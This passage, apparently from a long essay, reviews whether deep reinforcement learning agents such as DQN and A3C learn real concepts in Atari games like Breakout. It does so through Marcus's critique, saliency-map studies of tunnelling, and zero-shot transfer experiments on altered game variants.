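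Such a failure still counts against a concept in the working sense, because whatever A3C had learned about paddles did not guide its behaviour when the paddle's height changed slightly. But the network may have correctly predicted where the ball was going. The test can't distinguish an agent that never linked the paddle to the ball's bounce from one that linked them only at the paddle's usual height.

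### Marcus's argument

Marcus discussed the experiment in January 2018, in a long critique of deep learning. He began with the video caption about DQN's tunnelling, and replied that the system has no real understanding of tunnels or walls. His argument can be set out in five steps. He does not spell out the second and third, but the conclusion needs them:

1. A3C trained on Breakout and then failed when the paddle was higher or a wall stood in the middle of the screen.
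2. A3C is a more efficient successor to DQN, so DQN would have failed as well.
3. A system with a concept of a paddle or a wall would cope with changes this small.
4. DQN therefore had no such concepts, only responses that worked in the situations it had trained on.
5. It is therefore misleading to credit deep reinforcement learning with learning concepts of this kind.

Marcus states his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. He writes both that the system "has learned no such thing" and that it did not acquire a concept of a wall "that was robust". He calls the solutions that deep reinforcement learning finds "often extremely superficial", which leaves room for exceptions. It takes much more evidence to show that DQN had no concept at all than to show that nobody had demonstrated a robust one.

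### From A3C to the program that tunnelled

Vicarious did not test DQN, but DQN would probably have had similar trouble, because both systems can use the same kind of convolutional network and DQN also trained with the paddle at a single height. Its much longer training could have helped or hurt. DQN saw far more ball positions and half-demolished walls, but never a different paddle height, so the extra training may have tied the network even more closely to the usual height.

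Kansky and colleagues also don't report that A3C ever dug a tunnel, so the agent that failed with the raised paddle may never have shown the behaviour that started the dispute. Their variations don't test whether an agent has a concept of a tunnel, because none of them moves the tunnel.

Generalizing from Vicarious's version of Breakout to Atari's is easier to defend. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) describes an A3C agent that scored over 400 points in Breakout, about as many as DQN. When the researchers altered the game and kept training the network, it took at least as long to learn the altered versions as a network trained from scratch. This makes it unlikely that the fragility Vicarious found came only from its own version of the game or from too little training.

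### From failure to the lack of a concept

The third step, that a system with the concept would have coped, is the weakest, because coping takes more than having the concept. With a barrier in the middle of the screen, a player must recognise it, expect the ball to bounce off it, and work out a new way to reach the bricks. A3C has no procedure for working anything out during play. It could in principle represent walls quite well and still aim straight at the new one, because its training never rewarded aiming around a barrier.

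The word "wall" also refers to two things. DQN tunnelled through a wall of bricks, which break and earn points when the ball hits them. The barrier that Vicarious added doesn't break or earn points, so it is more like the sides of the screen than the bricks. An agent's failure to avoid it is weak evidence about whether the agent has a concept of a brick wall.

The raised paddle is a better test because the old way of playing still nearly works. One version of A3C was given object maps that marked every pixel of the paddle, so it did not have to pick out the paddle from the colours on the screen. It averaged 11.10, compared with 0.60 without the maps, but with spreads of 17 and 20 points the difference could be due to chance, and its score was still far below the Schema Network's. If A3C's only problem had been recognising the paddle, the maps should have solved it. The results fit better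 with a policy that depended on where the paddle was, though poor training would also explain them.

Kansky and colleagues take this comparison to suggest that giving object information to systems like A3C can improve generalisation, while Vicarious's post calls the improvement minor. The post's description fits the numbers better, since the maps made no real difference with the middle wall or the random target. They seem to have helped most in juggling, where A3C's average rose from −39.35 to −17.52.

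Kansky and colleagues write that humans "have no trouble" with such variations, which is very plausible, but they report no human scores. People also bring years of experience with balls and bats to the game. A3C had seen only one kind of paddle at one height, so nothing in its training indicated that the height was unimportant. The same was true of the Schema Network, but its designers had given it rules that work at any height. The experiment shows how useful that built-in assumption is, but leaves open whether a network without it could learn the same thing from more varied games.

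The evidence supports Marcus's more cautious claim. Training on a single layout gave A3C no robust grasp of the paddle, and DQN's tunnelling was not good evidence that DQN had done any better. His claim that DQN had learned only "specific contingencies" is stronger than the experiment can support, because a network with a partial concept that failed outside a narrow range could have produced the same scores.

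### From one agent to deep reinforcement learning

What an agent learns from deep reinforcement learning depends on its network and on the games it plays. Vicarious tested A3C and an extension of it after training them on very few layouts. Marcus adds that his team at Geometric Intelligence, a company he founded, had "similar results" with a slalom game, but he gives no figures and doesn't describe the test.

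Other results are less discouraging. The agent in Vicarious's Space Invaders lost only part of its advantage when the bunkers moved. *Toybox* (2019), which presents rebuilt Atari games that experimenters can alter, describes a Breakout agent that succeeded with balls travelling at angles it may never have seen in training. That agent was trained with proximal policy optimisation, another deep reinforcement learning method. It had at least learned something more general than a list of familiar pictures, though its success does not show that it had a concept of a ball. Marcus was right that good scores alone don't justify saying that an agent has concepts. The 2017 experiment could not show whether other networks or more varied training would produce them.

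### Why adversarial noise is different evidence

Marcus supports his argument with 2017 work by researchers at Berkeley and OpenAI, who attacked DQN, A3C and other game-playing agents with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network go wrong, usually by adding faint noise. In a well-known case from image recognition, a network identified a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added noise too faint for people to notice, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

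The attacks on game-playing agents test something different from Vicarious's experiments, although Marcus treats the results as comparable. Raising the paddle changes the game, so the agent has to act a little differently, whereas adversarial noise changes only the image and leaves the right action the same. The attacker also searches for a pattern that will cause an error. A successful attack shows that such a pattern exists among an enormous number of possible ones, but not that the agent would fail after an ordinary change that was not chosen to make it fail. Because the noise usually covers the whole image, the error also does not show what the network has learned about any particular object.

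It's also disputed whether adversarial examples show a lack of concepts even in image recognition. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes experiments in which networks trained only on adversarial examples classified new, ordinary pictures well. Networks trained on pictures without the features that adversarial attacks exploit did worse on ordinary pictures. The networks were apparently responding to real regularities that people don't notice. In an earlier draft of the article, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner also says that some altered pictures fool people, and that people can often guess which label a network will give to a picture that looks meaningless.

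These findings concern networks that classify pictures, and they may not carry over to agents that play games. But they show that a network can be vulnerable to noise and still have learned something that applies to new cases. Adversarial noise is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on such a system, but it is much weaker evidence than the raised paddle about whether an agent has learned the concepts of paddles and walls.

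### Replies and Marcus's later statements

The first replies came within days and did not address Breakout. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called the article disappointing and objected that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings". He gave the example of machine translation, in which a network represents the source sentence before it produces the translation. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, agreed and said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

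Dietterich's objection does not settle the dispute, because Marcus had also written that deep networks form intermediate representations, such as units that respond to horizontal lines. The two researchers disagree about whether these representations are general enough to count as concepts. A Breakout network must represent the paddle in some way to play, but a representation that works only when the paddle is at one height would fit Dietterich's description and also support Marcus's complaint.

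Buckner replies in more detail. He argues that critics such as Marcus often judge networks against an idealised picture of human thought, and he answers four of their complaints: that networks need too much data, fail on adversarial examples, cannot be interpreted, and exploit the reward instead of solving the problem. On the last point, he notes that human players do the same, citing people who spent hours building and dismantling statues in Fallout 4 to earn experience points. However, he explicitly sets aside the complaint that learned strategies don't transfer to "radically different tasks or stimuli", which he regards as an open empirical question. A paddle a few pixels higher is hardly radically different, so he neither defends DQN against Marcus's main evidence nor concedes the point.

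Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, sides with Marcus but goes further, calling the failure of neural networks to extrapolate beyond the range of their training examples "absolute". He argues that a network trained on finite data must fail outside the region the data cover. Vicarious's own results count against such a sweeping claim, since its A3C agent kept most of its advantage in Space Invaders when the bunkers were higher than any it had trained with.

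Marcus has since defended the critique, though more as a judgement on deep learning in general than as a claim about Atari games. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, a December 2018 essay in Nautilus, he complained that LeCun had misrepresented him and noted that the critique had explicitly advised against abandoning deep learning. In 2022 he published another widely debated article, which argued that larger networks would not be enough to produce general intelligence. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he called that article "right on the money" and wrote that he would raise the same concerns again, changing little except the examples and the title, which he would soften slightly. He drew his evidence there mostly from the language models and self-driving cars of early 2024 and did not discuss the Breakout paddle or tunnel.

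## Does the agent aim at tunnels? A test that moved the tunnel

In DeepMind's 2015 evidence, the program chose where to dig the tunnel, and Vicarious never moved it. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst moved the tunnel in 2018 and 2019 by editing the wall of bricks in a rebuilt version of Breakout. They did this partly to check a newer kind of evidence, the saliency map, which marks the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. Trained Breakout agents seemed to attend to the tunnel on these maps.

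### How a saliency map is made

The best-known maps of Breakout agents come from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Their method blurs one small patch of the screen at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. The blurred frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades to zero around it. If the ball lies inside the patch, the network can no longer tell exactly where it is. For an agent that estimates the value V of the current state, the saliency of the patch is

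S = ½ × (V(I) − V(I′))²

Suppose the estimate is 20. If blurring the edge of the wall lowers it to 18, that patch has a saliency of 2. If blurring an empty corner lowers it to 19.9, the saliency is 0.005. The program repeats the calculation at every fifth pixel across and down, and colours the frame by saliency. A second map shows saliency for the policy, using the scores from which the network computes its action probabilities.

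Greydanus and colleagues checked the method by training networks to copy an expert player. Some networks were given "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's next move, while others were given random hints. The two kinds of agent played indistinguishably, but the maps highlighted the hints only for the agents that could use them. So the method can find a region that affects a network's choices, but the check did not test whether a map can show what that region represents to the network, which is the harder question in the case of the tunnel.

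### What the maps seemed to show

The Breakout agent in this study was an A3C network with added memory, trained on 40 million frames. It switched abruptly into what Greydanus and colleagues call a "tunneling mode", although they had expected possible tunnel sites to stand out from early in the game. In their example, the value map was almost blank, but twenty frames later the far left of the wall lit up and stayed lit for the next 70 frames.

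In the policy map, by contrast, most of the saliency was on the ball and paddle. A3C chooses its moves from the policy alone, so the maps are weaker evidence that the agent aimed at the gap than that it expected more reward once bricks on the left were missing. DeepMind's value curve had already suggested that the agent expected more reward then.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues made a stronger claim, this time about DQN. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the network's output among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. They trained six networks, saved each one at 200 stages of training, and ran every saved version on the same recorded frames. Relevance rose first on the ball, then on the paddle, and after 40 to 50 stages on the tunnel.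 They concluded that the maps show the agent "purposely wants to build a tunnel".

However, they had defined the tunnel as the cleared part of the leftmost and rightmost columns, so a network that had merely linked missing bricks at the edges with high reward would produce the same curve. A different kind of map, which shows how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel, showed no response to the tunnel in the same six networks. When a fully trained agent lost a ball with the paddle against the right-hand wall, it kept choosing "right". Because nothing on the screen changed, it pressed the button for a new ball only when a random move did so. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted this as a failure to transfer knowledge from earlier in the game.

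Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar pictures. They built a module into the network to show which regions of the screen the network weights most heavily. One of their Breakout agents kept its attention on the upper part of the screen after it had destroyed several bricks there, even when the ball had gone elsewhere. They speculated that the agent had no high-level concept of digging a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". The attention maps fit both this account and purposeful digging equally well.

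### Mirroring and sliding the wall

Toybox, the Amherst group's set of rebuilt Atari games, lets experimenters move the tunnel. They can stop a game at any frame, export its state (the position of the ball, the paddle and every brick), edit it and resume play. The longer *Toybox* paper of 2019 reports that agents trained with three different algorithms scored about as well in the rebuilt games as in the originals, so results from the rebuilt games should be some evidence about the originals too.

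Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used it to test the tunnel claim. Their agent was an A2C network, a close relative of A3C, with the same convolutional design as DQN, trained for 40 million steps. They first restated the claim as a falsifiable hypothesis that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore steers the ball towards it. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

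They took a frame in which the tunnel was strongly highlighted and changed it in several ways:

- They mirrored the bricks, so that the tunnel appeared on the opposite side.
- They mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, so that everything kept its relative position.
- They slid the bricks sideways by various distances, first with the ball and paddle in place and then with both moved to the far left.

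The saliency did not follow the tunnel in either mirrored frame. The saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall slid left and strengthened when the wall slid right. The frame with everything mirrored is the most informative because it only swaps left and right. Mirroring only the bricks also changes how far the ball and paddle are from the tunnel, which could reasonably change what the agent expects. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the tunnel and the saliency had appeared together because both were tied to one location.

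We would expect this from an agent that had learned about missing bricks in a particular place. Nothing in the network's design makes it treat left and right alike. If the agent nearly always dug on one side during training, it rarely saw a finished tunnel on the other. That may explain the failure, but the failure still counts against the agent having a concept of a tunnel in the working sense. Training with tunnels in more places might have given the same network a more general grasp of them.

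The result is also limited because Atrey and colleagues tested only one trained model, a choice they call "arbitrary". They present the Breakout result as saliency maps of individual frames, without averages over many frames, and they did not measure where the agent sent the ball.

### How far saliency can stand in for behaviour

The same study gives a reason to take that last limit seriously. In Amidar, a maze game in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Changing the displayed score does not affect the maze or the enemies. Atrey and colleagues altered it in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They followed the first 1,000 steps of play, with 50 samples for each condition.

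Altering the score harmed play to varying degrees, usually because the agent died early. The saliency map had therefore correctly marked the score as important. Because Amidar is deterministic, the agent can use the score to track how far along a familiar route it is. An agent that relies on this has learned a shortcut, though unfamiliar digits may also have disrupted the network in some less specific way. But the saliency of the score stayed much the same across alterations, and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27 for one type of map).

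The Amidar result weakens the Breakout one, because if behaviour can change while saliency stays the same, saliency might also change while behaviour stays the same. The mirrored maps show that a highlighted tunnel isn't enough to conclude that the agent aims at tunnels, but they can't prove that the agent would have failed to use a tunnel on the other side.

Researchers had seldom checked such arguments. Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that rested on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, and only three of the 46 came with further experiments. To test whether a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, for example, researchers placed an extra pellet right beside the agent, which went past without eating it. The "tunneling mode" claim was among the 43 without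 further experiments.

People can easily see false patterns in saliency maps. While watching Amidar, Atrey and colleagues thought enemies became more salient as they approached the player. But they found almost no relationship between salience and distance, either when they measured it over 1,000 frames or when they moved the enemies nearer and farther themselves.

The blurring method also has a technical flaw. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) replaced the learned weights in the output layer of DQN agents with random ones. A faithful map should then change a great deal, because that layer most directly influences the choice of action. The maps made by blurring changed relatively little, apparently because the method adds up the effects on all actions, including those the agent would not choose. This objection is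 weaker for the tunnel in the value map, because the value estimate is a single number. But none of the five methods that Huber and colleagues compared did well on all their measures.

There is nothing to check a map against, because nobody knows independently what a trained network is responding to. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, still describe this as an unsolved problem. They have rebuilt the Atari console so that researchers can apply such methods to it. Every step of the console's working is known, so researchers could use it to test which methods give true explanations, though this would not directly explain any agent.

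### Where the agents sent the ball

The more direct test is to give an agent an almost finished tunnel and see whether it uses it. The first *Toybox* paper (2018) describes this test on two agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. In the ordinary game, they averaged 407 and 777 of the 864 available points, respectively. For each brick in the wall, the experimenters removed the rest of its column, so that one hit would complete a tunnel. Each agent had 30 attempts per brick, each with one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play.

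The agent has a strong incentive to use such a tunnel, since a single hit opens the way to fast scoring behind the wall. An agent that recognised tunnels should aim for the nearly finished one wherever it was.

Neither agent aimed at the tunnel. Whatever the wall looked like, the first tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen and the second to the centre. The median time to remove the target brick ranged from 17 steps to 400. The longer *Toybox* paper reports that an agent trained for 50 million steps removed one central column very quickly, the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left somewhat more slowly, and all the rest at about the same slow pace.

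Some bricks are harder to reach than others. For instance, the ball has to travel up a narrow shaft to hit the top brick of an otherwise empty column. That could explain differences between rows, but columns equally far from the centre should be about equally hard to reach. The speed in the centre may not reflect aiming either, since the agent tended to position its paddle so that the ball went straight up after the launch.

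A related test left one brick on the screen. A player who understood how the ball bounces should be able to aim at it, but the agent's median time again varied widely from brick to brick, from 20 steps to 400, with no symmetry across the wall. With more training, the agent removed more of the bricks quickly, but never all of them. The first *Toybox* paper suggests that the agents may have learned only to keep the ball in play. That would be enough for a high score, because a ball that stays in play long enough will hit most of the bricks by chance. It would also fit the better agent's behaviour when the ball came straight down. The agent sometimes hit it back repeatedly with the exact centre of the paddle and made no progress.

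These tests support the same conclusion as the mirrored maps and measure what the maps could not. But they cover only two agents, neither of which had practised on walls with a single gap in an unusual place. An agent could also recognise a tunnel but lack the skill to hit it, although these agents succeeded quickly when the tunnel was in the centre, which shows that they could exploit one where they usually sent the ball.

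The findings may not carry over to DQN. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents with each of four algorithms and added up the saliency on each object in Breakout. The bricks received about 20% of the saliency in the A2C and proximal policy optimisation agents, and about 60% in the DQN agents. Consistent with this, new brick colours ruined DQN's scores but left the other two kinds of agent almost unaffected. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks made no measurable difference to any of them.

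DQN therefore relied on the bricks much more than the agents in the Amherst tests did. It might have responded to a gap in an unusual place even though the other agents did not. But its performance collapsed when only the colour of the bricks changed, so what it had learned about them was probably not general. Neither Atrey and colleagues nor the Toybox team tried moving the tunnel for a DQN agent.

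## Altered screens, moved characters and the games' own variants

Vicarious trained its A3C agents for only 200,000 frames and did not publish their scores in the original game, so it is hard to tell how well they had learned to play before Vicarious moved the paddle. In four experiments published between 2018 and 2022, researchers trained agents for tens of millions of frames or more and measured their play in the original game before changing it. Three of the four tested DQN or one of its successors.

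### Lines drawn on the background

*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, by Shani Gamrian and Yoav Goldberg, tests the smallest changes. Their A3C agent could score over 400 points in Atari's Breakout. They drew extra shapes on the background without changing the rules. For the main test, they used an agent that had trained for 43 million frames and scored 302 points in the ordinary game.

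| Shape added to the background | Score with the new screen | Score with the screen translated back |
|---|---|---|
| A rectangle the size of a brick | 3 | 362 |
| A square that jumps between three places | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left | 0 | 338 |

Random play averaged 1.7 points in DeepMind's tests, so the agent in the middle column had lost all its skill. Gamrian and Goldberg conclude that the network "does not necessarily learn the game's concepts" and relies heavily on the exact images.

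By contrast, new brick colours barely affected the A2C agents that Beylier and colleagues tested. The results may differ because the changes were in different parts of the screen. The ball is only a few pixels across, so lines or squares in the space where it travels could hide it or be mistaken for it. Gamrian and Goldberg did not test this explanation.

They also tried fine-tuning, which means training the already trained network further on the altered game. They tried adjusting all the layers, freezing some, and resetting others to random values, and ran each set-up three times for 60 million frames. None of this beat training a new network from scratch. With the rectangle on the screen, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while the fine-tuned ones had trouble reaching 200 and varied widely from run to run. One possible reason is that a fully trained A3C policy puts nearly all its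 probability on a single action in each situation, so the agent rarely tries another when that action stops working.

### Translating the new screen back into the old one

The right-hand column of the table shows a remedy that does not change the agent's network. A second program redraws each altered frame as an ordinary Breakout frame, and the agent chooses its move from the redrawn frame.

The second program is a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. One produces pictures, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. To train it, Gamrian and Goldberg ran untrained agents in both versions of the game and collected about 100,000 frames of the altered one. They had no matching pairs, such as the same moment of play with and without the lines. Instead they trained two translators, G₁ from the new screen to the old and G₂ from the old to the new,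 and required that a round trip return the original picture:

G₂(G₁(t)) = t and G₁(G₂(s)) = s

where t is a frame of the altered game and s a frame of the ordinary one. This discourages a translator from turning every altered frame into the same convincing picture of Breakout, because the second translator could not then recover the original.

Some translations left out the ball, and others smudged or omitted bricks. The agent still scored at least 300 points in every version.

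A low score alone doesn't show whether an agent failed to recognise a scene it could handle or recognised the scene and acted badly in it. Here the policy was the same before and after translation, so it could already return the ball, but the lines had stopped the network from connecting the new picture with what it had learned. Vicarious's raised paddle involves both problems. A translator could redraw the paddle at its usual height, but the real ball would still arrive early, and the agent would have to move sooner than it had learned to.

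The translator did the recognising, so the remedy does not show that the agent had a robust concept of a ball. The whole system was not playing zero-shot either, because the translator had trained on frames of the altered game and Gamrian and Goldberg chose among versions of the translator by the agent's score. The table also reports only one test game for each change. These limitations hardly explain a rise from 3 points to 362, though they would matter if the scores were close.

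The same method worked less well in Road Fighter, a Nintendo racing game, where both kinds of failure appear. An agent that scored over 10,000 on the first level scored zero on each of the next three, which have different scenery. With translation it scored 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. It drove fast and recovered from crashes, as it had learned to do. But the translator drew colourful bonus cars as red ones, so the agent sensibly steered away from them, losing 1,000 points each time. It also had trouble with winding roads, which the first level does not have, and better translation alone would not have taught it to steer along them.

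### States on and off the agent's usual path

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) kept the game's graphics but changed the situation the player faces, which adding lines does not do. They rebuilt Amidar so they could edit it. The maze has 88 track segments and five enemies, and the player earns points the first time it covers each segment.

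They sort the states of a game by whether an agent could have met them:

- **On-policy states** are those the agent reaches with more than some tiny probability when it follows its own policy from the usual start.
- **Off-policy states** are within reach of some other policy, but this agent rarely or never gets there.
- **Unreachable states** are valid positions that no policy can produce from the usual start. For example, Amidar always opens with every segment unfilled, so an opening board with one segment already filled is unreachable.

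An agent does well on a set of states if it passes two tests in each of them. In simplified form, these are

|v̂(s) − v(s)| < δ and v*(s) − v(s) < β

where v̂(s) is the network's estimate of its future reward, v(s) is the reward its policy actually brings, v*(s) is the most any policy could bring, and δ and β are small tolerances. The agent must predict its own results accurately and also play nearly as well as possible.

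A high score in the ordinary game shows only that an agent plays well in on-policy states. Success in off-policy states is also weak evidence of generalisation by itself, because an agent that stored a separate value for every position could learn all those values with enough exploration. Witty and colleagues therefore regard unreachable states as the real test of generalisation.

They trained an improved version of DQN until its reward levelled off after about 50 million actions. To put it in off-policy states, they let it take over games that people or other agents had begun, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions partway through its own games. To create unreachable states, they changed one thing before play began. They either removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a track segment, filled one to four segments, or started the player somewhere else,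 at a safe distance from the enemies.

The agent played worst when segments were already filled or the player started in a new place. It often stood still until an enemy caught it, sometimes before it had covered any segments. In one example, filling just one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this brought the level slightly closer to completion. Games were consistently shorter when they began in unreachable states than when they continued from off-policy states, and the network's predictions of future reward were less accurate. The network always overestimated future reward in both kinds of states, whereas in the ordinary game its errors were small and about equally likely to be too high or too low.

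The altered games weren't too hard to learn. Agents trained on boards with filled segments scored 77% as much as the original agent did in the ordinary game, and agents trained with random starting places scored 90% as much. The test with missing enemies is less informative, because even the agent trained on it reached only 14%.

Witty and colleagues compared the activity in the network's last layer in the new states with its activity during training. The states that harmed play most produced activity furthest from anything in training, which the researchers describe as a failure to "recognize" those states. This is only a correlation, but it fits what happened when Gamrian and Goldberg altered the background.

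Other evidence suggests that the agent's training had been too narrow. When Witty and colleagues began every training game with 50 random actions, the agent scored almost twice as high in the unreachable states and in positions taken from people's games. With one enemy moved, it scored nearly as well as an agent trained on exactly that change. Because of the random opening moves, the agent trained with the player in many more places and the segments filled in many more orders, while the network and the rules stayed the same. Halving the size of the fully connected layers also helped. Longer training slightly reduced generalisation, even though it raised the ordinary score.

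### DQN on the games' original variants

In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested DQN on modes and difficulty settings that the games' designers had created for players decades earlier. This avoided some of the risk that researchers who invent their own changes might unintentionally pick ones that support their case. They trained DQN on the basic versions of four games for 50 million frames and tested it on nine variants, averaging the results over five training runs and 100 games per run.

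The basic scores were 31.4 in Freeway (where a chicken crosses a busy road), 9,034 in the maze game Hero, 72.5 in Breakout and 698.8 in Space Invaders. The Breakout score is far below DeepMind's reported 401.2, partly because these agents trained on a quarter as many frames and played with unreliable controls. The last column of the table gives the score for repeating the single best action.

| Variant | Trained on the basic game | Same, with regularisation | Trained on the variant | One action repeated |
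|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway: the same, with a harsher penalty for collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Freeway: cars that vary their speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Hero: start at level 5 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 1,425.2 | 75.8 |
| Hero: start at level 10 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 326.1 | 12.0 |
| Breakout: invisible bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
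| Space Invaders: moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields, wider cannon | 140.4 | 146.0 | 698.5 | 180.9 |
| Space Invaders: invisible aliens | 179.0 | 290.0 | 518.0 | 174.6 |

In most of these variants, the agent trained on the basic game did little better than a program that repeats one action whatever is on the screen. In the busier version of Freeway, it did much worse than a program that only presses "up", which moves the chicken toward the top, where it scores. Breakout is the clearest exception. With the bricks hidden, the agent kept 60% of its ordinary score and did far better than the single-action program, so it must still have been following the ball.

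Farebrother and colleagues tested the network every 500,000 frames during training. In the busier versions of Freeway, the score first rose along with the score in the basic game, then fell as training continued. The agent had at first learned something that worked in those versions too, but lost it while adapting to the basic game. In Hero, agents could reach the third or fourth level from the normal start but did very badly when they began at the fifth, which adds few new elements. The researchers suspect that the network had memorised routes.

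### What regularisation gained

This rise and fall is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network adapts to the details of its training examples at the expense of new cases. The standard treatment is regularisation, which makes it harder for a network to do so. Farebrother and colleagues combined two forms of it. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, here 5% in the convolutional layers and 10% in the first fully connected layer, so that the network can't rely on a few of them. A weight penalty changes what training tries to minimise to

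prediction error + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

with λ set to 0.0001, which discourages large weights.

Regularisation improved zero-shot play modestly. It raised the score in seven of the nine variants, most clearly in Space Invaders with moving shields, although scores there varied greatly between runs. In the busier versions of Freeway, the regularised agents beat DQN trained on those versions, but only because DQN had learned almost nothing there. The regularised agents only matched the score from constantly pressing "up".

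A small gap between training and test scores can be misleading, as the Breakout results show. The regularised agent scored 34.1 with visible bricks and 31.0 with invisible ones, keeping 91% of its score. The ordinary agent kept only 60% but scored higher in both versions. Regularisation had slowed learning of the basic game so much that the regularised agent started from a lower score.

Regularisation helped more when the agents could keep training on the variant. After 50 million further frames with invisible bricks, the regularised network reached 96.1 points and the ordinary one 69.1, while networks trained only on that variant averaged 55.2 after 100 million frames. Over the first 10 million of those further frames, the ordinary network's score fell from 43.4 points to 11.5, while the regularised network's rose from 31.0 to 48.2. The ordinary network had some useful knowledge of the game,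 but in a form that further training easily destroyed.

This suggests that a network can fail a transfer test and still have learned something general. That knowledge is not yet a concept in the working sense, though, because it didn't guide behaviour until the network had trained on millions more frames.

### A stronger agent and 72 versions

The best evidence for zero-shot transfer comes from DeepMind. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) trained Rainbow-IQN, a much improved descendant of DQN, for 200 million steps. They covered all 24 variants of Breakout, 32 of Space Invaders and 16 of Freeway, counting the basic versions. Because some variants are harder than others, they also trained a separate agent on each variant for just as long and expressed the zero-shot score as a percentage of that agent's score.

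The basic agents scored 264.6 in Breakout, 2,168 in Space Invaders and 33.1 in Freeway. The table shows what happened when only one feature changed.

| Change | Trained on the basic game | Trained on the variant | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breakout** | | | |
| Ball passes through bricks (Breakthru) | 316.5 | 386.3 | 82% |
| Player can catch the ball | 201.4 | 298.6 | 67% |
| Paddle a quarter narrower | 86.1 | 155.8 | 55% |
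| Player can steer the ball in flight | 212.4 | 420.1 | 51% |
| Invisible bricks | 22.0 | 247.0 | 9% |
| **Space Invaders** | | | |
| Bombs zigzag | 1,243 | 2,250 | 55% |
| Invisible aliens | 278 | 838 | 33% |
| Shields move | 427 | 1,656 | 26% |
| Bombs fall faster | 260 | 1,783 | 15% |
| Wider cannon | 106 | 1,939 | 5% |
| **Freeway** | | | |
| Harsher penalty for collisions | 33.1 | 33.1 | 100% |
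| Cars vary their speed | 18.3 | 33.3 | 55% |
| Denser traffic | 0.4 | 25.8 | 1% |

Breakout transferred much better than the other games. Across all its altered versions, including those that combine several changes, the median was 58%, against 9% for Space Invaders and 3% for Freeway. A few of the Breakout percentages overstate how well the agent transferred. In Timed Breakout, which shows the time instead of the score and requires the player to clear one wall quickly, it reached 163% of the score of an agent trained on that version, but only because that agent scored a poor 71.9 points. Without the timed versions, the median is still 55%. An agent that had learned only particular pictures should not have done this well on so many variants.

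Rainbow-IQN used better algorithms than DQN and trained on four times as many frames, but it transferred almost no better to the Freeway variants. With denser traffic, DQN scored 0.2 and Rainbow-IQN 0.4. With cars that vary their speed, they scored 15.8 and 18.3.

Making the bricks invisible hurt the stronger agent more than the weaker one. The stronger agent's score fell from 264.6 to 22.0, while DQN's fell from 72.5 to 43.4. The agent trained with invisible bricks scored 247.0, so a player can do well without seeing the wall. The loss came from how the network responded to a screen without a visible wall. The stronger agent's longer training may have tied its play more closely to the state of the wall, similar to the effect of training on one road in Freeway, but the two agents differed in too many ways to be sure.

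Rusu and colleagues then used analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in scores is associated with each feature of the game and whether one feature's effect depends on another. Every feature except zigzagging bombs had a significant effect on zero-shot scores. The largest effects came from traffic density in Freeway, cannon width in Space Invaders, and the choice of rules in Breakout. The Breakout result needs care because the analysis used raw scores, and the three sets of rules produce points at different rates. The effect of the rules was large partly because the agent scored more in Breakthru than in the ordinary game.

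Features also interacted strongly in all three games. In Breakout, the agent reached 55% with a narrower paddle and 51% with a steerable ball. With both changes it reached 13%, compared with the roughly 28% expected if their effects were independent.

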